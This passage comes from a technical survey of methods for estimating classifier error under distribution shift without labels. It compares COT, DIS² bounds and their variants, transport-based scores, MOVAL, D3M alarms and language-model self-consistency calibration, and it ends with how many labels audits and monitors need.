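| **MNIST → MNIST-M** | 13.3 | 13.6 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| **Office-31 (three image domains)** | 38.7 | 41.6 | 11.4 | 7.8 |
| **Research papers over time** | 9.1 | 25.3 | 12.1 | 1.3 |

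The table again gives mean absolute errors in percentage points. COT was far better than both confidence methods on Office-31 and MNIST-M, and the best of all the methods on corrupted CIFAR-100. It was the worst on ImageNetV2, perhaps partly because that set has only about ten images per class, the smallest number at which COT had worked well in the earlier tests.

The last row averages results for four networks that classify research papers using the citations between them. COT's estimate was off by 5 to 7 points for three of the networks and by 31 for the fourth. Average confidence was off by 30 for that same network but by no more than about 3 for the others. A user with only one network and no labels would not know whether the estimate was off by a few points or by about 30.

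Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, used a less demanding test. They measured how well a fitted line relates each of 12 label-free scores to a fixed model's true accuracy across many shifted test sets. Their measure of fit was the coefficient of determination, R², which is 1 when all points lie on the line.

| Score | Information used | Average R² |
|---|---|---|
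| **Nuclear norm** | confidence and spread over classes | 0.984 |
| **COT** | confidence and class frequencies | 0.971 |
| **Class transport distance** | predicted class frequencies | 0.935 |
| **ATC** | confidence | 0.891 |
| **Average confidence** | confidence | 0.863 |

The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values of the matrix of all predicted probability vectors, and it is large when predictions are confident and spread over many classes. The class transport distance measures how far the predicted class frequencies are from equal. When the true classes are equally common, this amounts to the pseudo-label shift. Although the distance doesn't use confidence, it tracked accuracy more closely on average than any of the confidence scores. Much of COT's success on balanced test sets therefore probably comes from the predicted class frequencies.

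A score can have a high R² and still be a poor estimate of the error. For example, a score that was always half the true error would have an R² of 1. Converting such a score into an estimate requires the fitted line, which can only be fitted with labelled examples of shifted data.

Deng and colleagues also used equal class frequencies as the reference for COT, then tested imbalanced targets. COT remained useful when the rarest class was at least 0.4 times as common as the most frequent one, but became less reliable below that. Average confidence stayed closely related to accuracy at every level of imbalance, while the class transport distance did poorly throughout. Deng and colleagues suggest adapting the reference when the true frequencies are known or can be estimated.

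Deng and colleagues also used the scores to rank different models on the same unlabelled data. COT's average rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.85, compared with 0.88 for the nuclear norm and 0.76 for ATC. On Camelyon17, the correlation was lower, at 0.68 for COT and 0.11 for ATC.

MetaEvaluator, the method in *Learning to Evaluate*, learns to predict a model's accuracy from three numbers that describe the shift. One is a sliced Wasserstein distance between the model's internal features on its training data and on the target data. MetaEvaluator is trained on many reference models and shifted data sets with known results. For image classifiers not used in its training, its mean absolute error was 3.8 points, compared with 17.5 for ATC. The comparison doesn't include COT.

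MetaEvaluator uses far more information than ATC because it adapts to each new model on labelled data sets with artificial shifts. A simpler method with access to similar data averages the new model's accuracy on the most similar labelled data sets, and its estimates were off by about 10 points. Labelled examples of other shifts therefore account for part of the improvement.

### Scores for individual predictions

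Transport can also help decide which predictions to trust. *OT Score* (Zhang, Liu and Cloninger, 2025) transports the target features to a finite set of source features, which can be as small as one average per class. The solution gives each source point y a weight w(y) and sends each target input x to the point with the lowest adjusted distance, |x − y| − w(y). The weights ensure that every source point receives its required share of the target.

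The OT score of a prediction is

lowest adjusted distance to any other class − lowest adjusted distance to the predicted class.

A high score means that sending the input to a different class would have a much higher transport cost. A score near zero means that the cost for another class would be almost the same, and a negative score means that the transport assigns the input to a class other than the predicted one. For the sensor, with source points at 0 and 1, equal weights already send half of target A to each point. The reading 0.4 has a score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the reading 1.4 has a score of 1.4 − 0.4 = 1. By this score, the prediction for 0.4, which is close to the threshold, is the less certain one. Target B gets the same two scores, although both of its predictions are wrong.

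Zhang and colleagues prove that transport matches the classes correctly, with high probability, under a condition on distances. In each domain, most examples of a class must lie in a compact cluster. The distances between source and target clusters of the same class, plus the clusters' diameters, must add up to less than the distances between clusters of different classes. A cluster that is a single reading has zero diameter. In target A, the same-class distances add up to 0.8 and the different-class distances to 2.0, so the condition holds. In target B, the two sums are swapped, so it fails. Checking the condition requires target labels, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to verify in practice.

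The OT score was tested by keeping only the highest-scoring predictions, measuring the error among them, and averaging this error over all possible cut-offs. On Office-Home, which contains images of everyday objects in four styles, the average was 0.175 for the OT score, 0.208 for a score based on similarity to class averages, and 0.215 for the model's confidence. The similarity score is the fairer comparison, because an adaptation method had supplied improved labels that the confidence score couldn't use. With labels from a simple clustering method, the gap between the OT score and confidence was smaller, at 0.174 against 0.181. The OT score can help a hospital decide which X-rays a doctor should check first, but it doesn't estimate how many of the remaining predictions are wrong.

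### Unknown class frequencies in the target

In *Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer*, Khodabandeh Yalabadi, Dehghani Amirabad and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when transport relies on the wrong class frequencies. They used transport to transfer labels from source to target examples, not to estimate error, but COT has the same underlying problem. If every source example has equal weight, each class can supply only as much mass as its share of the source. A class that is rare in the source but common in the target therefore has too little mass, and some of its target examples receive other classes' labels.

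One experiment used gene-activity measurements from separated cells as the source and measurements from intact tissue as the target. Transport found only 5% of the endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, although all its endothelial labels were correct. It assigned so many cells of other types to the largest source class that only 19% of the labels for that class were right. In 30 of the 33 cases where a class had run short, most of its examples went to the largest source class, and in no case did most go to the nearest class.

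These mistakes were hard to detect. Confidence on the wrongly labelled cells was still 85% of normal, and five methods for detecting problems from the output succeeded in only 10 of 135 tests. Relaxing the required proportions recovered only part of the loss, because a looser constraint doesn't determine which class should receive the freed mass.

Giving the transport the true target class frequencies raised the share of correctly labelled cells from 39% to 72%, and macro-F1, a class-averaged score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.322 to 0.623. The true frequencies are unavailable without target labels, so Khodabandeh Yalabadi and colleagues also tried several ways to estimate them. The best estimate for the cells came from a first round of nearest-neighbour labelling. It raised the share of correct labels to 62%, which is 69% of the gain from using the true frequencies.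 On Office-Home, a different transport-based estimate was best, with 59% of the gain.

Lipton and colleagues' method, which assumes label shift, reached only 45% on the cells because the change in measuring technique had altered the inputs within each class.

An evaluator could likewise run COT with estimated target class frequencies in place of the source frequencies, but the estimate must not just repeat the model's predictions. If the predicted class frequencies serve as the reference, every input keeps its predicted class and COT reduces to average confidence. The method of Lipton and colleagues has the same effect in target C. Because the model makes no mistakes on the source and classifies every target part as sound, the method estimates that every part is sound, and COT's error estimate falls from the correct 0.5 to 0.1.

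## Benchmarks of an upper bound built for one classifier

COT estimates a model's error but does not give an upper bound on it. Rosenfeld and Garg derived one by adapting the Ben-David bound, whose HΔH-divergence compares two classifiers. Their method, DIS², fixes one classifier as the deployed model h and searches only for the other, which they call the critic.

The method measures the disagreement discrepancy between h and a second classifier g:

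Δ(h, g) = target disagreement(h, g) − source disagreement(h, g).

If g is the true labelling rule y*, disagreeing with g is the same as being wrong, so

target error(h) = source error(h) + Δ(h, y*).

This equation holds whenever one rule labels both source and target. Nobody can compute Δ(h, y*) without target labels, so DIS² puts a critic in place of y*. The evaluator trains the critic to agree with h on the source and disagree with it on the target, which pushes its discrepancy as high as possible. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true rule, then

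target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + Δ(h, critic).

An evaluator can measure both terms on examples that played no part in training the model or the critic. With n_S such examples from the source and n_T from the target, the bound needs a sampling allowance of

√[(n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_S · n_T)]

to hold with probability 1 − δ. The 4 is there because a source example can move the total in either direction. It adds 1/n_S if the model is wrong and the critic agrees with it, and subtracts 1/n_S if the model is right and the critic disagrees. A target example can only add. For 1,000 examples from each domain and δ = 0.01, the allowance is 0.11. For 5,000 it is 0.048, whereas the sampling term in the original Ben-David bound was about 9.7 for the same number of product reviews. The allowance is so much smaller because it covers one model and one critic instead of every pair in the class.

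### Critics for the sensor

If the critics for the sensor model are thresholds, the largest discrepancy is 0.5, which the threshold 0.2 reaches on all three targets. Apart from sampling, the bound is 0.5 for A, B and C, the same as the Ben-David bound with λ* assumed to be 0. It holds for A, is exact for C and fails for B, where the true rule has a discrepancy of 1 and no threshold comes close to it. Critics that can give each reading any label reach a discrepancy of 1 for A and B, so the bound then holds for B but is vacuous for both.

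Fixing the model helps on other targets, though not on these. Suppose a more sensitive sensor reads −5 for sound parts and 5 for cracked ones. The interval from −1 to 2 contains the whole source and none of the target, so half the HΔH-divergence is 1 and the Ben-David bound is vacuous. But any threshold that agrees with the model on the source also agrees with it on −5 and 5, so the largest discrepancy and the DIS² bound are both 0. This bound is correct unless the new sensor has also reversed its polarity.

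### How the critic is trained

For neural networks, Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics. Each critic is a linear function of either the network's last-layer features or its logits, the raw scores for each class. They chose these because earlier experiments suggested that a linear function of existing features can often classify shifted data well. If so, one of these critics is close to the true rule, and the worst critic for the model should have an even larger discrepancy than that one.

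Counting disagreements gives no gradient to follow, so training uses smooth losses instead. On the source, the critic minimises cross-entropy with the model's predictions as labels. On the target, it minimises

log(1 + exp(score of the model's class − average score of the other classes)),

which is small when the model's class scores well below the average of the others. Some earlier methods simply reversed the sign of cross-entropy, which led to much smaller discrepancies.

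A poor search for a critic leaves the discrepancy too small and the bound too low, as can also happen with domain classifiers. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train several critics and keep the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out data. This choice is safe if at least one critic fixed before that step satisfies the assumption, because the maximum can't be lower than that critic's measured discrepancy.

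Restricting the critics also lowers the bound. In one set of tests, Rosenfeld and Garg gave the critic fewer and fewer principal components, the directions in which the features vary most. The bound fell steadily and eventually dropped below the true error. Around that point, critics took longer to learn to agree with the model on the source data. The first score Rosenfeld and Garg tried, based on how directly agreement rises during training, was roughly proportional to the gap between the bound and the true error. They suggest using this score to decide how far to restrict the critic.

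### The 2023 trial

Rosenfeld and Garg tested DIS² on 11 vision datasets that included satellite images, tissue slides, drawings and corrupted photographs. They trained some models on source data alone and others with four methods that also use unlabelled target data. Two of these methods, DANN and CDAN, use domain-adversarial training. The table gives mean absolute errors and coverage at δ = 0.01.

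| Method | Mean error, other features | Coverage, other features | Mean error, adversarial features | Coverage, adversarial features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average confidence** | 0.106 | 12% | 0.108 | 2% |
| **ATC** | 0.067 | 30% | 0.084 | 18% |
| **COT** | 0.069 | 26% | 0.081 | 18% |
| **DIS², features** | 0.281 | 100% | 0.192 | 100% |
| **DIS², logits** | 0.150 | 99% | 0.094 | 75% |
| **DIS², logits, no sampling term** | 0.083 | 76% | 0.064 | 42% |

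An estimate that erred equally often in both directions would have about 50% coverage. COT's coverage was 26%, so it underestimated the error in about three cases out of four, by 8.5 percentage points on average, and the gap grew as the true error rose. DIS² on logits was more than twice as far from the true error on average, but it nearly always overestimated it. Part of that distance comes from the sampling allowance, which is at least 0.18 for some targets because they had only 68 test images, however many source images there are.

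The percentages for non-adversarial features are consistent with a total of 90 cases. DIS² on logits failed in one of them, by about 0.1 points. Even if the cases were independent, one failure in 90 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%, and they aren't independent, because the trial used the same shifts with several training methods. Rosenfeld and Garg also chose logits after seeing on these same benchmarks that logits gave tighter bounds that still held.

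They then tested whether a safety margin could make the other methods' estimates as reliable as those of DIS². For each dataset, they used the labels of the other datasets to find the constant that would raise a method's coverage on them to 95%, then added that constant to the method's estimates. With this margin, COT had a mean error of 0.140 and a coverage of 94%, both close to DIS². The appendix shows that COT at the 95% setting is no less accurate than DIS², although they describe the adjusted estimates as less accurate in the main text. The sizes of the misses were very different, though. When COT's estimate with the margin was too low, it was too low by 6.5 points on average. Aiming for 99% coverage raised COT's mean error to 0.232 and its coverage only to 96%.

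For someone with labelled examples of many earlier shifts, then, COT plus a margin is a serious competitor. DIS² needs no such examples.

### Why domain-adversarial features break the bound

The drop to 75% coverage was predictable from the definition. Any critic can be turned into a domain classifier that labels an input "source" if the critic and the model agree on it and "target" if they disagree. With equal numbers of source and target inputs, its accuracy is

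(1 + Δ(h, critic)) / 2.

Domain-adversarial training changes the features until classifiers can't tell source data from target data. If none of these classifiers is right more than 55% of the time, no critic can have a discrepancy above 0.10. Apart from sampling error, the bound then can't exceed the source error by more than 0.10, whatever the target error is.

The extreme case is target B after the engineer subtracts 0.4 from every reading. Every critic then has a discrepancy of 0, so the bound is 0 although the model is always wrong.

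Rosenfeld and Garg identified this weakness from the theory and reported the adversarial models separately. When the bound failed on them, it was too low by 5.3 points on average, compared with 9.7 for COT. With critics that use the full features, the bound still had complete coverage, although its mean error was 0.192.

### ODD

In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) try to make DIS² less pessimistic. Where source and target inputs overlap, the critic has to both agree and disagree with the model on the same kind of input. They argue that this conflict makes training unstable and leads critics to disagree more than necessary. Overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (ODD) therefore counts disagreement only outside the overlap.

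The bound keeps its form but needs two assumptions. Outside the overlap, the critic's discrepancy must be at least that of the true rule. Inside the overlap, the model's mistakes must not make up a larger share of the target than of the source. In practice, Mishra and Liu train a domain classifier and weight each target input's disagreement loss by the probability that the input comes from the target, so inputs that look like source data contribute little.

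On 4,000 synthetic datasets with two features, DIS² critics began to disagree with the model on source data as the overlap grew, while ODD critics kept agreeing with it. Mishra and Liu then repeated most of the 2023 trial.

| Critic | Features | DIS² mean error | DIS² coverage | ODD mean error | ODD coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logits** | not adversarial | 0.153 | 98.9% | 0.119 | 93.4% |
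| **Full features** | not adversarial | 0.284 | 100% | 0.254 | 98.9% |
| **Logits** | adversarial | 0.088 | 75% | 0.074 | 73% |
| **Full features** | adversarial | 0.189 | 100% | 0.166 | 93% |

ODD was closer to the true error but had lower coverage in every row. At δ = 0.01, a valid bound should fail in at most 1% of cases, but ODD on logits failed in 6.6% even without adversarial features. Most of these failures were small, averaging 2.9 points. Mishra and Liu suspect that the domain classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap.

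The one text task was to recognise toxic comments. The source data excluded comments labelled as mentioning Black people, and the target data contained only those comments. The true target error was about 35%, the DIS² bound 42% and the ODD bound 37%.

The assumption about the overlap can fail even when covariate shift and overlap both hold. Suppose outdoor photographs make up 40% of the source and 60% of the target, and the model misclassifies half of the outdoor photographs and none of the indoor ones. Its error is then 0.2 on the source and 0.3 on the target. The critic with the largest discrepancy disagrees with the model on every outdoor photograph, which gives a discrepancy of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and a valid bound of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. If everything counts as overlap, the ODD discrepancy is 0 and the bound is 0.2, which is below the target error of 0.3.

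Weighting by a domain classifier doesn't help in this case. An input that is r times as common in the target as in the source gets a weight of r/(1 + r). Without weights, the critic raises the discrepancy by disagreeing with the model on that input whenever r > 1. The weights raise this threshold to about 1.62, because r²/(1 + r) must then exceed 1. Outdoor photographs have r = 1.5, so the critic learns to agree with the model on all of them.

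### Losses that train the wrong critic

Mishra and Liu think that DIS² critics disagree too much. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found that the standard training losses can make the critics disagree too little. Both can be true, because a critic's discrepancy can be much larger than the true rise in error and still be smaller than the largest available discrepancy, which is the one the argument for the bound relies on.

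A training loss is consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic, also maximises the discrepancy. Marchant and colleagues prove that Rosenfeld and Garg's loss isn't consistent when there are more than two classes. With K classes, a critic that minimises it still agrees with the model on inputs that are up to (2K − 2)/K times as common in the target as in the source. For ten classes, that factor is 1.8, compared with 9 for a loss that Ginsberg and colleagues proposed in 2023.

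On the outdoor photographs, with ten classes and r = 1.5, the critic that minimises Rosenfeld and Garg's loss gives the model's class a probability of 0.13 and each of the other nine about 0.10. The loss depends on the average score of the other classes, so minimising it raises all nine scores together and none exceeds the score of the model's class. The critic therefore still predicts the model's class, so its discrepancy is 0 instead of 0.2 and the bound fails just as ODD's does.

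Marchant and colleagues replace the disagreement loss with

−log(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the critic gives to the model's class. For two classes, this is equivalent to the earlier losses. They state that it is consistent for any number of classes, but their proof assumes that a class with the highest probability has more than half of the total, which is guaranteed only for two. For the outdoor photographs, the new loss is lowest at p = 0.4, however the remaining 0.6 is divided. If one other class receives all of it, the critic disagrees with the model, as it should. If nine classes share it equally, each gets 0.067 and the critic still agrees.

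A simple fix is to count the critic as disagreeing whenever p is below 0.5. Even without this fix, the new loss should work better in practice, because it raises the other classes in proportion to their current probabilities, so a class that is slightly ahead of the rest tends to widen its lead.

The experiments support this. In a replication of the 2023 trial with 130 combinations of shift and model, the new loss reached the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of cases. On domain-adversarial models, the bound failed 13 times with the old loss and 6 times with the new one. With either loss, however, the bound failed more often than δ allows when δ was small. Rosenfeld and Garg had found no such excess among non-adversarial models, and the adversarial models may account for part of the excess here.

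Marchant and colleagues also built targets to defeat the bound. They altered up to half the target images, changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range, which is too little to change what the images show. They designed each alteration to make the model wrong while the critic still agreed with it. The table shows three CIFAR-10 targets, each from a single run.

| Target | Share altered | True error | Bound, old loss | Bound, new loss |
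|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Newly collected images** | 0% | 0.093 | 0.194 | 0.287 |
| | 50% | 0.357 | 0.202 | 0.285 |
| **Frost** | 0% | 0.169 | 0.265 | 0.567 |
| | 50% | 0.357 | 0.270 | 0.519 |
| **Pixelation** | 0% | 0.320 | 0.479 | 0.769 |
| | 50% | 0.489 | 0.439 | 0.653 |

On the newly collected images, the attack almost quadrupled the error but left both bounds nearly unchanged and too low. On the other two targets, the bound with the new loss stayed above the error, mainly because it was very loose before the attack. Across all eight datasets, the bounds failed more often as the share of altered images rose, and the new loss always gave the fewest failures.

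A larger discrepancy also helps detect harmful shifts, which is the purpose of Ginsberg and colleagues' method. It raises an alarm if a critic can disagree with the model much more on new data than on source data. Marchant and colleagues found that the new loss separated harmful shifts from harmless data better on heart-disease records with five levels of severity. With only ten patients, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.82 to 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

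### What "almost provable" means

The theorem behind DIS² assumes that Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, critic). Adding the source error to both sides gives the target error on the left and the bound on the right. So the assumption is equivalent to the bound, and only the sampling allowance is left to prove. Rosenfeld and Garg point out this equivalence.

Formally, DIS² still meets the definition of a certificate, because its assumption is explicit. But by that standard we could turn any estimate into a certificate. For example, COT plus 0.1 is an upper bound if we assume that the error is at most COT plus 0.1. Other assumptions in this field don't just restate the bound. An engineer can consider whether label shift is plausible, for example, without knowing the model's error, and unlabelled data can sometimes refute it.

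With DIS², someone who doubts that the error is below 0.3 can ask whether the true rule is likely to be worse for the model than every simple rule that fits the source. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that it usually isn't, because nobody chooses the true labels to make a particular model fail. If all reasonably simple rules that fit the source imply a low error, they consider a low error more likely than a very complicated true rule. This is an argument about plausibility, and the warning drawn from it about domain-adversarial features was correct. It doesn't apply when someone chooses the target to make the model fail. Reversed polarity is also a simple rule to an engineer, even though no threshold can express it.

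Mishra and Liu's general version allows source and target to follow different rules. It compares the critic with the best joint classifier, and λ* returns as an extra term. They then remove λ* by assuming one common rule, as Rosenfeld and Garg had done. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026), a later work on estimating performance under shift, keeps both λ* and a maximum over pairs of classifiers in its bound. Bazinet and colleagues use their surrogate, a second classifier with its own error guarantee, in the opposite way to the DIS² critic, because they can train it to imitate the model and disagree with it as little as possible.

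*Certify or Refuse* (2026) gives an exact limit on what any method can do without such an assumption. It considers systems that may decline to answer, and certificates stating that the system answers at least a share β of target inputs with an error of at most α among its answers. Suppose a share q of target inputs lies where the source has no data, and the system makes no mistakes elsewhere. Since the data don't determine the labels in the unsupported region, a certificate is possible only if

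q ≤ 1 − (1 − α)β.

For α = 0.05 and β = 0.8, q can be at most 0.24. For targets A, B and C, q is 1.

An evaluator who has target labels can check afterwards whether the DIS² assumption held. Rosenfeld and Garg did this for non-adversarial models on targets with at least 500 examples, allowing a one-in-a-million chance of error. They confirmed the assumption in 56% of cases for critics that read the full features and in 26% for critics that read logits. With 1,000 examples from each domain, the test confirms the assumption only if the measured target error is at least 0.235 below the sum of source error and discrepancy. The test left the remaining cases undecided, and larger labelled samples would settle more of them.

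## Evidence from deployment data and from small labelled checks

Rosenfeld and Garg could check their assumption afterwards because the benchmark targets came with labels. Research on data from real use also needs labels to check its assumptions. In the radar and hospital studies below, the researchers used labelled recordings and trained their models after the recordings were made. None of these studies followed a model in live operation.

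### Radar detectors in changing seas

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* applies COT and COTT to radar under the names POT and TPOT. A detector decides whether each cell of an echo contains a target or only clutter, here mostly reflections from the waves. A coastal radar in Yantai, China, recorded the data in smooth to rough seas over three days in November 2022. The targets were two steel buoys, passing cargo ships and a simulated object added to the echoes.

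The engineers used 71 recordings of about a minute each. They trained eight detectors, each on a single recording, and tested each detector on the other 70. They then grouped the 560 results by true error rate and gave every group equal weight, so that many easy recordings wouldn't outweigh a few bad failures. The table shows the average absolute difference between estimated and true error, in percentage points.

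| Classes | Average confidence | ATC | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 32.2 | 27.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| **3** | 35.8 | 29.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| **4** | 37.0 | 30.4 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| **5** | 38.3 | 31.8 | 9.5 | 6.2 |

If there are two classes with known frequencies and the detector puts everything in one class, as in target C, the predicted frequencies determine the error exactly. COT's accuracy therefore suggests that most of the detectors' mistakes in rough water were in one direction. With more classes, mistakes between them can cancel out in the totals, which may be why the estimates got worse.

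These recordings suit COT's assumption that class frequencies stay the same, because the buoys stay in place and the engineers control the simulated target. But the engineers say that labels are lacking in practice partly because targets appear unpredictably, which could also make class frequencies change. If many ships leave, for example, COT's estimate can be far too high. The engineers also concede that the method may miss mistakes that preserve the class totals, such as a swap of two classes, and Target B is such a case.

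### Medical images from other hospitals

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that corrects a model's confidence separately for each predicted class. A single correction for all classes tends to leave models overconfident on common classes and underconfident on rare ones. MOVAL's full version averages three corrected estimates.

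The medical tests used existing labelled collections. One task was to classify skin lesions. The others were to mark the heart, the prostate or stroke damage on MRI scans. For these, the F1 score measures how well the marked region overlaps the true one. The figures are again average misses in percentage points.

| Target data | Measure | Average confidence | ATC | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Skin lesions, seven other collections** | accuracy | 20.8 | 8.3 | 3.9 |
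| **Heart, four other sites** | F1 | 15.9 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| **Prostate, five other collections** | F1 | 18.9 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| **Stroke damage, artificial distortions** | F1 | 23.2 | 15.3 | 2.1 |
| **Stroke damage, 12 other scanners** | F1 | 51.8 | 40.5 | 25.5 |

The last two rows are for the same task. MOVAL's estimates were off by about 2 points on artificially distorted scans but by more than 25 on scans from other machines, so a team that tested it only on distorted scans would have underestimated its error. Li and colleagues also chose a different combination of estimates for each task and measure, so results on a new task may be worse than those in the table.

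The test with only rare classes in the target used CIFAR-10 photographs, not medical images. The most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. When the target contained only the two rarest classes, the class-by-class correction reduced the average miss from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large for most decisions.

The correction can fail here because it relies on how often the model's predictions of each class are right, which depends on how common the class is. In the earlier cough example, 10% of source patients have pneumonia, and half of the patients the model flags have it. If everyone in the target has pneumonia, the model flags 90% of them, always correctly. An estimator that still assumes half of the flags are wrong puts the error at about 45%, when the true error is 10%. The method of Lipton and colleagues would get this case right, because it tracks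 how often the model flags patients with pneumonia and patients without it.

Li and colleagues say that MOVAL can inform a decision to deploy but can't guarantee safety. They advise manual review or more labelling if the estimate falls below the acceptable level, if different confidence scores disagree, or if the class frequencies seem to have changed a lot. For severe shifts, they recommend a small labelled sample from the target.

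### Alarms instead of error rates

An alarm only has to detect that a model has become worse, not measure by how much. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called D3M.

1. Train the model with a last layer that produces a distribution over the class scores for each input, instead of one fixed set of scores.
2. Draw many samples of held-out source inputs. For each sample, generate a number of alternative sets of predictions from the distribution, and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model.
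3. In use, repeat this with an equally large sample of unlabelled inputs. Raise the alarm if the highest rate reaches a level that only a share α of the source samples reached.

If nothing has changed, each check raises a false alarm with a probability of about α, so weekly checks at α = 0.05 produce two or three false alarms a year. Unlike DIS², D3M needs no source data once the model is in use, which helps where privacy rules prevent a hospital from sharing or keeping patient records.

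The alarm is closely related to average confidence. Each alternative prediction is drawn at random from the model's class probabilities, so without rescaling it differs from the model's own prediction with probability 1 minus the confidence. The expected disagreement rate is therefore the average-confidence estimate of the error, and taking the highest of several rates adds only sampling fluctuation. Nguyen and colleagues also rescale the scores to make the draws more varied, but the result still depends on the model's confidence. If the sensor model's confidence stays at 90% on target C, the alarm is unlikely to sound, although half the predictions are wrong.

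D3M was tested on heart-disease records, photographs, tissue slides and the records of hospital patients in general internal medicine. For the hospital patients, the model predicted whether they would die within 14 days. The reported results show few false alarms under harmless shifts and detection rates competitive with those of standard methods. The hospital test used past records, not a live trial. The true outcome in this task is known after two weeks, so the alarm mainly saves time.

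The proof that D3M can distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones depends on assumptions about the shift and the labelling rule. Without such assumptions, no label-free alarm can distinguish target A from target B. If the labelling rule changes but the inputs don't, D3M raises an alarm with a probability of only about α, however many mistakes the model makes.

### Language models

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) proves a guarantee for language models without using labels, but the guarantee concerns an answer's self-consistency rather than its correctness. Self-consistency is the probability that a second, independent attempt at the same question gives an equivalent answer.

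Their method has the model answer each of many unlabelled questions twice and records whether the two answers agree. It then fits a rising step function that converts an existing score, such as the probability of the answer's words, into a confidence C. On average, the gap between C and the self-consistency S shrinks roughly like n^(−1/6) for n questions, so halving it takes about 64 times as many questions. The guarantee assumes that the questions are drawn independently from the target distribution. If users start asking different questions, the evaluator can restore the guarantee by collecting new ones and repeating the fit.

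Let Z be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At each level of confidence,

|average Z − C| ≤ |average S − C| + |average Z − average S|.

The theorem bounds only the first term on the right. Estimating the second requires labels, as does estimating λ* and entanglement. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a self-consistency of 1 and an accuracy of 0. Zollo and colleagues found that self-consistency tracked correctness across 36 combinations of model and benchmark. This supports using the method on similar questions, but it doesn't bound the second term on other kinds of questions.

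*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) deals with causes that the model can't read from the text. For example, a model that sorts patients by their doctors' notes can't use a test result that nobody wrote down. If such results become more common or more important, an estimate that adjusts only for changes in the text may be too optimistic. The paper gives a bound that depends on the strength of these omitted variables. Inferring this strength requires target labels, so an evaluator without them has to assume it.

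### What a few hundred labels can establish

If an evaluator labels n randomly chosen target examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

target error ≤ observed error + √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)].

With 300 labels and 95% confidence, the allowance for sampling error is 7.1 percentage points. The bound requires correct labels and a random sample from the target distribution, and it applies to later use only while that distribution stays the same. It doesn't require source data or assume overlap between source and target, covariate shift, or a limit on the model's slope.

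Exact binomial limits are tighter than Hoeffding's when errors are rare. With 15 errors in 300 examples, the exact upper limit is about 7.6% instead of 12.1%, and with no errors it is 1.0%. Even ten labels would distinguish target A from target B. All ten predictions would be correct on A, putting the error below 26%, which is lower than the 0.5 that the Ben-David bound gives under its assumption about λ*. All ten would be wrong on B.

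An evaluator needs many more labels when the true error rate is close to the permitted limit. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, study systems that answer only when they seem reliable enough. Suppose an evaluator wants to certify, with 95% confidence, that at most 10% of the answers are wrong. If the true error rate is 5%, the evaluator needs 179 labelled answers for an 80% chance of obtaining the certificate. Certifying 50 groups of users at once takes 450 labels per group, or 22,500 in all. If the true error rate in each group is 9% instead of 5%, it takes 13,407 per group.

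A small random sample may also contain no examples of a rare class. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a random sample of 300 contains no pneumonia patient 74% of the time. The sample still bounds the overall error, but it usually provides no information about how many pneumonia cases the model misses.

Two 2026 papers use small labelled samples from the target to build prediction sets. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses one part of the sample to train a second model that predicts where the original model fails, and the other part to set the threshold for including a label. The resulting sets contain the true label with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%, whatever the shift and however poor either model is, though a poor model makes the sets larger. This guarantee is an average over the whole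 target, so the sets may fail consistently for a small group. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that has memorised 90% of the population and fails on everyone else.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* calculates the cost of a guarantee for each class separately. If the sets must contain the true label for 90% of every class, with 95% confidence for all K classes together, the labelled sample, which the paper calls an audit, can exclude a class from any set only if it has at least

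ln(0.05 / (2K)) / ln(0.9)

labelled examples of that class. This comes to 57 examples per class for ten classes and 101 for a thousand. Precise thresholds require more. The number of classes matters less than how rare they are. If one of ten classes makes up 0.1% of the target, finding 57 examples of it at random takes about 57,000 labels.

### How long a labelled monitor takes

An audit describes the target only at the time it is done. Someone has to keep labelling to detect later changes, and small changes take many labels to detect. Suppose a model's error rises from 5% to 7.5% because the link between inputs and labels has changed. A single test with a 5% chance of a false alarm needs about 540 labels for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If staff label one request in 20, the model handles about 10,800 requests while they collect those labels, and makes about 270 more errors than it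 would have at the old rate. Repeated tests need stricter thresholds, so they take longer.

Priye and colleagues simulated such changes on a dataset of requests to a digital assistant by turning a share of the confident, correct predictions into errors and leaving the inputs unchanged. At a severity of 2.5%, a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic detected the change within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of runs.

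At a severity of 5%, recalibrating with new labels restored the share of correct answers to 91%, but the system then answered only about half of the requests. At 10%, the system could not certify any answers. Weighting by the inputs can't help in these cases, because the inputs haven't changed.

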